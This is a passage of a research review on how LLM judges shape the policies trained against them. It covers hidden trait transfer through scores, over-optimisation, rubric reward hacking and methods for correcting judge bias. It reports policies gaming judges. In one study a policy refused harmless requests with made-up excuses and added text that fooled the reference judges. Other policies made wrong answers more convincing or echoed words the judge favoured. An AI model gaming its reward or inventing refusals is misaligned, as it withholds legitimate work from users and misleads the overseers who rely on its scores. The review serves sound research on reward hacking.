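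They then repeated the whole cycle, with the trained models writing new lists for the judge. The traits strengthened over repeated rounds, as the abstract reports, but only under imitation. There, the gap between the normal and swapped models grew from 1.22 to 1.92 points for cats and from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions. Under DPO it shrank from 13.34 to 8.24 for cats and from 13.24 to 9.58 for lions, and it nearly disappeared for pandas.

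The study describes its channel as one bit per comparison, but a judge that picks the best and worst of five lists selects one of 20 possible outcomes, or about 4.3 bits. The error margins on the study's win rates are exactly what 50 separate questions would produce, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ. The 50 questions are also rewordings of one question.

The method also requires access to the judge's internal probabilities, which ordinary judging doesn't use. In a smaller experiment, Magistrali and colleagues had the judge state in writing which of two lists it preferred, according to its "inner preferences". If the labels had no effect, the normal model should favour the judge's animal more than the swapped model does on about half of the questions. It did so on 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues took this to mean that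 written verdicts resist the effect, but the 0% for cats is far below half, which is a strong result in the wrong direction. For cats, the normal and swapped models both usually beat the control, so something other than the direction of the labels was changing the preference. A judge that had itself learned its preference from a teacher's lists did better for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

Preference pairs in ordinary prose may transfer traits to a wider range of models than number lists do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with pairs selected from an existing collection because they fitted a biasing instruction for one small model. Training on these pairs with DPO increased sycophancy or misaligned behaviour in that model and in four unrelated ones. Feng and colleagues note that other researchers attribute similar transfer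 between models to faint traces of meaning in the text. Any model can pick up meaning, whereas a link between owls and the number 654 is probably specific to one set of weights.

### One judge's score as the whole reward

Training on labels built from the difference between two instructions is very different from how developers train with a judge. Kim and Choi (2026) used standard GRPO in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, with one judge, groups of eight answers and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The policies were two very small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. Each wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47, and rules blocked the animals' names.

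The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model. Kim and Choi gave it a favourite animal either with an instruction or by training it on 400 examples of that preference. The reward for a list was the logarithm of the probability that the judge would have written it. Two policies, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals made 48 combinations. Kim and Choi excluded two because under 30% of the starting policy's lists in them followed the rules.

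Any policy's animal preferences drift during training, whatever the judge likes. Kim and Choi therefore trained policies in pairs that began with the same weights and prompts. One policy had a judge that favoured, say, warblers, and the other had a judge that favoured slugs. They measured each policy's margin, the logarithm of the probability it gave to "warbler" minus that for "slug", averaged over 40 questions. The amount of transfer is

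$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Delta B_{\text{warbler judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{slug judge}}\big]$$

where $\Delta B$ is the change in the margin over 80 steps. Drift common to both policies cancels. Its spread across runs was 1.4 to 8.5 times that of the transfer, so a comparison of one policy before and after training would mostly have measured drift.

Kim and Choi found transfer in 17 of the 46 remaining cells at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one in twenty such findings should be a false alarm. All 17 went in the judge's direction, including in cells where the policy wrote only numbers. In one cell, some lists contained words that hint at slugs, such as "squishy" and "gooey", but the other 16 results don't depend on that cell. A stricter correction that accounts for cells sharing models and questions leaves ten cells, even at a looser 10% rate.

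### Four stages, from judge to answer

Kim and Choi divide the route into four stages, and the warbler–slug pair illustrates each one. In this condition, the policy was Qwen, the judges had learned their preferences through training, and the lists contained numbers.

Emission is the trace a judge's preference leaves in its scores. Judges that favoured different animals disagreed about 20% more on the same lists than judges that favoured the same animal. The warbler judge tended slightly towards lists with larger numbers.

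The policy can absorb the judge's preference for warblers from rewards on number lists only if its probability of producing the rewarded lists and its probability of saying "warbler" tend to rise together. In this experiment they did. The correlation between the judges' disagreement and the policy's own link to warblers was 0.33, and simple statistics of the numbers accounted for more than half of it.

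Transfer is the change that builds up over training. In the first eight pairs of runs, the margin rose by 0.049 on average under the warbler judge and fell by 0.034 under the slug judge. With 16 pairs, $S$ was 0.036, and every pair moved in the judge's direction.

Behaviour here means whether the change reaches the policy's answers. The warbler's probability as an answer to open questions rose relative to the slug's, but only slightly. An $S$ of 0.036 means that the ratio between the two names' probabilities differs by about 7% between the two policies ($e^{2 \times 0.036} \approx 1.07$). If the names began equally likely, this would move one of them from 50% to just under 52%.

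An effect of that size rarely shows in what a policy writes. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve cells, and in two of them the choice of animal shifted in the judge's direction. In one, the warbler–slug pair with Llama, policies trained under the warbler judge chose the warbler about one percentage point more often than those trained under the slug judge. Neither shift is distinguishable from chance after correction for twelve tests. Another Llama cell, with sloths and lemurs, had twice as much transfer but no change in sampled choices. The transfer there did not extend to the capitalised word "Sloth", with which a direct answer would begin.

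### How well the account holds up

To check that the judge's preference caused the transfer, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list in two sloth–lemur cells. They then rewarded both policies with the average of the two scores, which removed only the part of the reward on which the judges differed. Transfer fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, and neither of the lower values differs reliably from zero. The policies still moved about as far from their starting point as before.

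Giving both policies in a pair the same reward is a good check that the measurement doesn't create the effect, but the result could hardly have come out differently, because the policies could then differ only by chance. Doubling the difference between the judges is a more demanding test. Its results were inconclusive, since transfer rose in one cell and fell in the other, and neither change was significant.

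The four stages explain results better than they predict them. Across cells, absorption before training correlates moderately with later transfer, at about 0.5. But the cell with the highest absorption showed almost no transfer, while another cell transferred with almost no emission and negative absorption at the start. A rule that used absorption to predict which cells would pass the test was right 57% of the time, less often than predicting that none would pass (61%).

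"Preference" may also be too strong a word for what these judges pass on. When Kim and Choi told judges to hate an animal, or merely that they had read about it, the judges' leanings on number size stayed largely the same. Transfer appeared in five of six cells when judges were told to love the animal, three when told to hate it and two with the neutral mention. When the instructions named both animals and differed only in which one to like, the trace in the scores shrank to a fifth of its size or less. Much of the effect therefore comes from having the animal's name in the judge's context, whatever the attitude to it. Some judges that had learned a preference through training, with no animal in their instructions, also transferred it, but transfer stopped when Kim and Choi balanced the wording of the training examples.

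### The judge and the policy need the same base model

Kim and Choi then changed only the judge, using Llama judges to score the Qwen policies and Qwen judges to score the Llama policies. They detected no transfer in any of the 46 cells. They also detected none in the 16 combinations they trained with judges of 8 billion parameters, half of which came from the policy's own family.

The other judges' scores still showed traces of their favourite animals, but on different lists. Their disagreements correlated at no more than 0.12 with those of the policy's own judge. The letters of the animal's name were the only cue all the judges shared, and number lists did not contain it. In Kim and Choi's terms, emission survives a change of judge but absorption does not.

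The average effect was 0.002 when the judges came from the other family, compared with 0.016 when the judge was the policy's own model. The uncertainty range for the smaller effect is −0.001 to 0.005, so it could still be about a third as large as the effect under the policy's own model. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that teachers pass on their preferences only faintly to students with different starting weights.

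The condition requires more than a judge and a policy from the same model family. A large Qwen model judging a small one, as in *MatrixReward*, would not meet it. Set-ups in which a model judges its own answers, as in Google's same-checkpoint experiment and DeepSeek's account of DeepSeek-V3, come closest. Nobody has tested the common case of a reward model built from the same base model as the policy and then trained on preference labels.

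The result also affects how to interpret the earlier finding that reward models keep some values of their base models. Unlike a preference that shows only in the size of numbers, that bias needs no special match between the policy and the reward model, because any policy can write "Freedom" and "Love" and any reward model can score them.

### Judges that like rude, harsh or persuasive answers

A favourite animal is harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits that developers would care about. They told one judge that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and its counterpart that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The policies still wrote only invented words or numbers. The experiment had twelve cells, with 40 pairs of runs in each.

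After 80 steps, Kim and Choi established transfer in six experimental conditions. The policy moved towards the judge's trait in four and away from it in two. The largest effect was for harshness in a Qwen policy that wrote invented words, where the average shift was 0.95 times its standard deviation across runs. If the results follow a bell curve, about five pairs in six moved towards the judge's trait. Under the judge that favoured rude answers, a Qwen policy that wrote numbers described itself as more polite than its counterpart did.

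The measurements cover how the policy describes its own manner, with questions such as "What is your style when you reply?" They do not show whether the policy would treat a user more harshly. Where the policy's implied choice between the two descriptions moved with the judge, it moved by at most one percentage point.

Kim and Choi call this a safety risk in standard GRPO and suggest screening judges by measuring emission and absorption before training. The measurements identified three cells that never transferred and predicted the direction in which the other nine began to move. But the two cells that ended up moving against the judge had first moved towards it, so the screen would have got their final direction wrong. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a judge can slightly change how a policy describes itself through scores on text that has no manner.

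### What the small experiments imply for large ones

| | Magistrali and colleagues | Kim and Choi |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 1.7B |
| What the judge supplies | The best and worst of five lists | A score for each of eight lists |
| Neutral judge's score | Subtracted | Left in |
| Training | Imitation or DPO on fixed pairs | 80 GRPO steps on fresh lists |
| Repeated runs | None reported | 8 to 28 pairs per animal cell |
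| Typical result | 0.3 to 9.5 points towards the animal | A probability ratio changed by about 7% |

The effects differ in size partly because the studies are designed differently. Magistrali and colleagues subtract the neutral score, which isolates the judge's animal preference. Kim and Choi keep the part common to all judges, which they calculate makes up 96 to 99.6% of the judges' effect in their design. Their study is therefore the better guide to training with a judge's scores, and they also repeated their runs. The larger shifts in the earlier study show how much effect a preference can have when isolated.

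Both studies rely on a judge's probability of writing a list, whereas an ordinary judge scores an answer's quality or checks it against a rubric. The experiment with written choices comes closest to ordinary judging, but its results went in the opposite direction from the one expected. So far there is no good evidence that a hidden preference passes through rubric scores.

Number lists also differ little in quality, which gives small preferences more influence. If the scores of eight answers to a real question have a standard deviation of 0.2, a hidden preference that adds 0.004 to one answer changes its relative score under GRPO by only about 0.02. If all eight answers are equally good and score the same apart from the 0.004, the favoured answer gets a relative score of about 2.6. In large-scale training, a hidden preference would probably matter most on prompts where the judge would otherwise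 score the answers about equally.

Other features of large-scale training could make the effect bigger. Feng and colleagues found that more varied data strengthened transfer from a teacher's text, and a large run involves far more answers than 80 steps do. They also found that a heavier penalty for moving away from the starting policy strengthened the transfer of a trait through selected preference pairs, so the penalty may offer little protection. Neither experiment used a judge's scores, and they studied mostly simple preferences.

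A judge that prefers harsh answers can usually pass on that preference directly by scoring the harsher of two answers higher, and people who read the answers could notice. Hidden transfer matters for traits that never appear in the scored text, where reading the training answers would reveal nothing. Comparing trained models would not easily reveal the transfer either. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the random seed accounted for 96 to 98% of the variation in transfer for a given animal pair, so a developer who trained one policy under each of two judges could not tell a shift of this size from chance.

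## Training hard against a judge's blind spots

If a judge favors warblers, its scores push the policy toward them, even if only weakly. A judge can also affect a policy through differences between outputs that its scores don't reflect.

### Where the score is flat

Anyone who has studied a judge's scores can predict which way its biases will push the policy. A blind spot doesn't push the policy either way, because answers that differ only in something the judge can't detect keep their starting odds relative to each other, whatever β is.

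A judge that can't detect falsehood can still push a model towards false answers if it rewards a trait that is more common in them. Suppose the judge gives confident-sounding answers one extra point. The starting policy gives true answers half the time, but only 10% of its true answers sound confident, compared with 40% of its false ones. At β = 2, the share of true answers falls from 50% to 32%, and at β = 4 it falls to 22%. False answers gain because they earn the extra point more often and the judge doesn't penalize them for being false.

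Some blind spots have little effect beyond the questions used in training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", in 814 runs. An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Lenient judges accepted some wrong answers, and the models memorised them. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points. Misjudged facts have little in common with each other, so the models had no pattern to learn.

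A judge's bias against a whole category of answers did carry over. One judge, which accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be correct, rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The Llama policy then answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before training, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When Yue and Vance blocked that phrase, it still got 94% of those capitals right. (Their title calls this a blind spot, but this report counts it as a bias because the judge scored those answers lower.) The form of an answer carried over too. Training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to long answers to new questions in all eight runs. The blind spots that matter most are therefore probably those a policy can exploit on almost any prompt by changing how it answers.

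### Why agreement on ordinary answers misleads

A judge's record on stored answers is weak evidence of how it scores the rare answers that training may favour. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting policy's answers has a form that the judge overrates by three points. A test set of 738 answers has almost an even chance of containing no answers of that form, and a single one would barely change the judge's agreement with people. At β = 3, training would raise the share of such answers from 0.1% to 89%.

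This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

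As the small model's score climbed, the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to the large model's score, using the distance $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ between the optimised policy and the starting one:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Best-of-$n$ means writing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at $d = a/b$, and the second peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The researchers chose the first formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000. Anthropic's over-trained constitutional models, which used stock phrases of comfort, had probably gone past a peak of this kind.

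Larger reward models and more labels gave better results, but the penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not. The large model's score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

Random noise in the small model's scores would not explain the fall. Suppose the small model's score equals the large model's score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing answers by the small model's score then gives a true gain equal to the apparent gain multiplied by

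$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. The true score rises more slowly than the small model's score but never falls. In the experiments the true score did fall, so either the noise was less regular than assumed here or the small models made systematic errors on the answers that training favoured.

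The "true" score in these experiments came from another reward model of the same design. The experiments show how a reward model diverges from the one it imitates when it is optimized against, but they don't measure how far the imitated model diverges from people's judgments.

### Checking the score with a second judge

Later studies kept this design and used a stronger language model as the reference judge, which scores the trained policy but plays no part in training it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged its answers against the same rubrics.

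Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit all three reference judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Scores on HealthBench, which the researchers did not use for training, rose and then fell, as in the 2022 study. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

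The weak judge made mundane errors. It accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred claims that were not in the answer, and gave credit for a related topic instead of the required one. The strong judge made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

The rubrics had a blind spot too. When the three reference judges compared answers using the rubrics, they preferred the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% checked that claims were true or that something was absent. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise, and even a judge that applied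 these rubrics perfectly would have rewarded this decline.

School arithmetic allows a cleaner check, because a program can compare the final answer with a key. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered maths problems in a format that suppressed its working, judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Rewarding the model for matching the answer key did not inflate the pass rate in this way.

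The damage a judge's blind spot can do depends on how often the policy is wrong. Let $A$ be the policy's accuracy, $F$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $M$ the share of right answers it rejects. The gap between pass rate and accuracy is

$$(1-A)\,F - A\,M \;\le\; 1 - A$$

At 20% accuracy the gap can reach 80 points, and it reached about 74 in Zhou's main experiment. When the model could write out its working, it got 84% of problems right and the gap was under 9 points.

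Judges that had taken no part in the training also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after it. The share accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. The policy's errors had become more plausible to language models in general.

### When the reference judge is misled too

Most requests have no answer key. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses general requests of this kind. The reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first and had also been trained on the reference judge's written reasoning. Each judge then supplied the whole reward for up to 1,200 GRPO steps. The policies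 were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B.

The two kinds of judge looked almost equally good on 738 stored answers. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the reference judge, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9.

In training they behaved very differently. Under every judge without reasoning, the policies' scores from the judge they trained against kept climbing, usually to the maximum of 9, while their scores from the reference judge eventually fell. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) likewise found that policies gamed weaker judges sooner than stronger ones from the same family. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the reference judge raised its agreement to 89.7, but the policies still gamed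 it. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't stop the gaming either.

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored well with both their own judge and the reference judge. The reference scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose sharply. Someone who saw only these curves would probably conclude that reasoning solves the problem.

Liu and colleagues then checked by hand about 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained under the 4-billion-parameter judge. The policy had stopped doing the tasks and instead consistently refused harmless requests for made-up reasons, then added text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as correct.

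The reference judge gave these outputs high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to target the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This ranked the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model that refused to write, above Gemini 2.5.

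A reference judge can therefore reveal over-optimisation only where its errors differ from the training judge's. If the two share a weakness, exploiting it raises both scores and looks like an improvement. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its panel may share errors with the training judges. It also counts only credits that all three panel members reject, so the number of wrong credits could be higher. Zhou's answer key doesn't have this problem, but it works only for questions with a checkable answer.

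How the judges came to share this weakness is less clear. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the reference judge's written reasoning, the policies went back to scoring well only with their own judge. One explanation is that a judge trained to copy the reference judge's reasoning also picked up its weakness, so a policy trained against that judge learned to mislead the reference judge too. This can't fully explain the shared weakness, because GPT-4.1 supplied none of the reasoning, although it and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI.

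### Removing one known bias

The obvious way to correct a known bias in a reward is to subtract it. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with length. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for 600 GRPO steps against a public reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer, with four runs at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
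| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open questions. A developer who tracked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both problems. Training without the penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence at the untrained model's level, so the penalty caused them.

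Without the penalty, stated confidence exceeded trivia accuracy by 24 points, and at λ = 8 the gap was 43 points. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the extra 19 points, and higher confidence for only 4. The experiment doesn't explain why a length penalty would make a model worse at trivia. The uncertainty range for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, so the four runs must have differed a good deal. The study also tested only one policy with one reward model.

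A likelier cause of the rise in confidence is the reward model's bias against hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one used here, by adding phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" to answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it out fell by 22.6% on average. A policy under pressure to be brief therefore gains from dropping hedges, both because the answer gets shorter and because its score rises. Lamparth and colleagues expect this is what happened but did not test it directly.

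When a developer removes one of a judge's biases, GRPO can also strengthen the ones that remain. Suppose four answers to a prompt are equally good. The judge adds 0.3 to the two long ones and 0.1 to the two confident ones, and one answer is both, so the scores are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. After GRPO's rescaling, the confident answers score 0.63 higher than the others on average. If the developer removes the length bonus, the scores become 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0, and the confident answers now score 2 points higher after rescaling. The judge's preference for confidence hasn't changed, but the push towards it has more than tripled because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, and most of that spread came from length.

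Checks on stored answers can miss all this. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Averaged over five reward models, it cut the correlation between reward and length across a whole set of answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. They also surveyed 30 published works on removing biases, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere. The Berkeley researchers' length penalty shortened answers without lowering their HealthBench score, but it may have had side effects that a total score doesn't show.

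Subtracting a known bias gives people back control over one feature, but the judge still determines how every other feature affects the reward, including features nobody has thought to measure. Corrections can also go too far. The developers of several recent reward models had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues found that these models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

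### Who wrote the exploit?

No one asked for a model that refuses to write essays, but the judge could be called the author of that behavior because its scores rewarded it. If another judge would have scored the refusals low, the reward for them is part of the first judge's contribution. This reasoning fits the rubric experiment, where the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one. It fits the refusals less well. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both gave them high marks, so swapping one for the other might have made little difference.

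The policy being trained also affects which of a judge's flaws get exploited, because training can only amplify what a policy already does at least occasionally. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested this with a judge built to accept any maths answer that left out the usual box around the final result. A policy that the researchers had seeded with this pattern began to exploit the flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. A policy without the seeding wrote only 5 of them in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw. The starting model may also have mattered in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers attributed the two Qwen policies' failure to match the Llama policy's benchmark scores to the different starting models.

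A judge may reward behaviour that nobody chose to reward. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that repeatedly revised an AI agent to raise its score from a judge. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely because the agent had begun to echo words to which the judge was sensitive. Nothing in the revision history had pointed the optimiser to those words, but echoing them was an easier way to score than doing the task well.

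"Neither" seems closest to the truth for a pure blind spot. A judge that can't detect an invented excuse hasn't settled a question that the rubric left open, as a judge does when it decides what counts as "mystery". But a blind spot rarely shapes training alone. The judges gave the refusals top marks because their scoring favoured well-justified refusals and they could not detect that the justification was false. The standard came from the judges' instructions and training, the false justification came from the policy, and optimisation combined the two.

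A developer can find many of a judge's biases by studying its verdicts before training. Predicting which blind spot a policy will exploit also requires knowing what the policy tends to produce, so *Which Loopholes Get Found?* measured how often each policy produced a given pattern before training and based its forecasts on those rates.

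## Studies that try to correct the judge's contribution

A length penalty gives people control of only one feature of the reward and can shift the bias elsewhere. If researchers filter out answers on which two judges disagree, or train a judge to interpret its rules consistently, a model still gives every verdict. Other researchers have tried to give people more control, either by breaking the judge's verdict into parts that people can read and change, or by measuring how much its verdicts differ from people's and subtracting the difference.

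### A constitution with adjustable weights

An ordinary reward model gives one number, and nobody can see what went into it. *From Constitutions to Control* combines separate scores into that number, and its researchers shifted three models' politics by changing two weights.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the full text of Claude's constitution. Copies of the model each took a section, found the behaviours it encourages or forbids, and wrote a rubric item for each, with a quotation, a definition and a scale. One item covers users who argue cleverly for crossing an absolute limit. A response that holds firm scores 0, one that wavers ("just this once") scores 1, and one that crosses the limit or comes close scores 2. AI models then revised the rubric over several rounds, after which it had 329 items. The experiments used only 89, mostly because the rest rarely distinguished one answer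 from another.

The reward is a weighted sum of the scores:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, g_i(x,y)$$

Here $g_i$ is the answer's score on item $i$ and $w_i$ is the item's weight. The constitution discusses priorities in prose, without numbers, so the researchers took the starting weights from AI feedback. They showed the model they were about to train the whole constitution and several candidate answers, and asked it to pick the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on until every answer was ranked. The same model scored the answers on the rubric items. They then chose the weights that made the rankings most probable under an extension of the Bradley–Terry model.

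They did this separately for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma's weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution, which Gemma could see while ranking, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Qwen's weight was close to zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. The same text therefore produced a different incentive with each judge, though each judge also ranked a somewhat different set of answers.

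An ordinary reward model would have hidden Gemma's preference, but here anyone can see it in the list of weights and change it. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.5 and sycophancy has 0.2. A blunt answer that scores 3 for accuracy and 0 for sycophancy gets 1.5, while a flattering one that scores 2 for accuracy and 4 for sycophancy gets 1.8. Changing the sycophancy weight to −0.2 lowers the flattering answer's total to 0.2, so the blunt answer ranks higher.

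To test the repair, the researchers asked the trained models to rate the same piece of writing for a user who liked it and a user who disliked it. As the penalty on sycophancy grew, the gap between the two ratings shrank in all three models, even for kinds of writing not in the training data, but it didn't close completely. The researchers partly blame scoring errors, because even under a heavy penalty a sycophantic answer can win if the model mistakenly gives it a low sycophancy score.

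They also tried constraining only the signs of the weights, so that desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. The AI's rankings then determined how much each item counted but could not reverse the direction set by the constitution, and the results were similar. This seems a good compromise for people who want to keep authorship of the objective, because deciding that flattery is bad is much easier than deciding that it should have a weight of −0.2.

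A further experiment deliberately added a gender bias to the labels. Each model recommended one of two jobs, one done mostly by women and one mostly by men, to a person with a male or female name. The researchers flipped a growing share of the labels to favour the stereotypical choice, then fitted both rubric weights and five conventional reward models to them. Policies trained with the conventional reward models picked up the bias and carried it over to film recommendations, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric's item on discrimination measures whether a model treats a man and a woman differently but not which of them benefits, so no weight on it can express a stereotype.

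The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers fitted the rubric weights to about 800 rankings, of which 200 carried the bias, but retrained the conventional reward models on 400 pairs, all of them biased. The outcome measures are more reliable than most because counting job recommendations and comparing two ratings don't require an AI judge.

This method lets people set the direction and relative weight of each incentive, but a model still decides what each rubric item means in a given answer. Gemma alone gave about 2.35 million such scores. If Gemma mistakes honest praise for flattery, a stronger penalty on flattery also discourages honest praise more. The method gives people no control over behaviours that the rubric leaves out. The researchers trained each policy to imitate the highest-scoring answer from a fixed pool, which leaves little opportunity to exploit scoring errors,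 and they leave open what would happen under reinforcement learning.

*BiasReducer* (2026) tries to correct an ordinary reward model in a similar way, by editing its final layer. The developer has to name in advance the attributes to correct for, such as length and confidence.

### A few human labels and many AI labels

Even when developers don't know what is wrong with a judge, they can label some pairs themselves and look at where the judge differs. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO).

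The judge labels a large set of $N$ pairs. People label a smaller set of $n$ pairs, and the judge labels those too. The corrected loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\ell(\hat z_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} w_i\big[\ell(\hat z_i) - \ell(z_i)\big]$$

where $\hat z$ is the judge's label, $z$ is the human one, and $\ell$ is the usual loss for a pair with that label. The first sum is what training would minimise with AI labels alone. The second estimates how much the loss is off because the labels came from the judge. The factor $w_i$ adjusts for human-labelled answers that came from a different model than the rest.

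Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 80% of the time, while people pick it 50% of the time. Trained on the judge's labels alone, a Bradley–Terry model gives longer answers a lead of 1.39 points, which multiplies their odds by 16 at β = 2. In 100 pairs labeled by both, the judge chooses the longer answer 80 times and people choose it 50 times, so the correction subtracts 30 percentage points from the judge's rate. Training then treats longer answers as winning half the time, which removes the lead even if nobody suspected that the judge favored length.

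Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. Ignoring constant factors, the shortfall is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\; e_w$$

where $v$ measures how varied the possible policies are, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and $e_w$ is the error in estimating the factors $w_i$. A good judge makes human labels go further. If the two disagree on 4% of pairs, the middle term is as small as it would be with 25 times as many human labels and no judge.

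The proof formalizes the instrument view by assuming that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with one fixed reward function, which the policy can express. The inconsistent raters whom Ghafouri and colleagues identified fit this assumption poorly. The proof also assumes that the human-labelled pairs cover every kind of answer that matters. Xia and colleagues offer a second method that drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and has the judge compare fresh answers during training, but its correction still comes from a fixed set of human labels. If training moves the policy to a kind of answer that nobody labelled, such as the invented refusals that fooled Liu and colleagues' judges, there are no human labels from which to estimate the judge's error and subtract it.

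The experiments are less convincing than the theory. In most of them, Xia and colleagues imitated a bad judge by flipping 40% of the labels at random, which adds noise rather than bias, and then restored the correct labels on a fifth of the pairs. Only the last row of the table uses a real judge, Qwen3 1.7B, with the larger Qwen3 30B in place of people. The figures are win rates, against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for the rest.

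| Task | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Mixed labels, corrected | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

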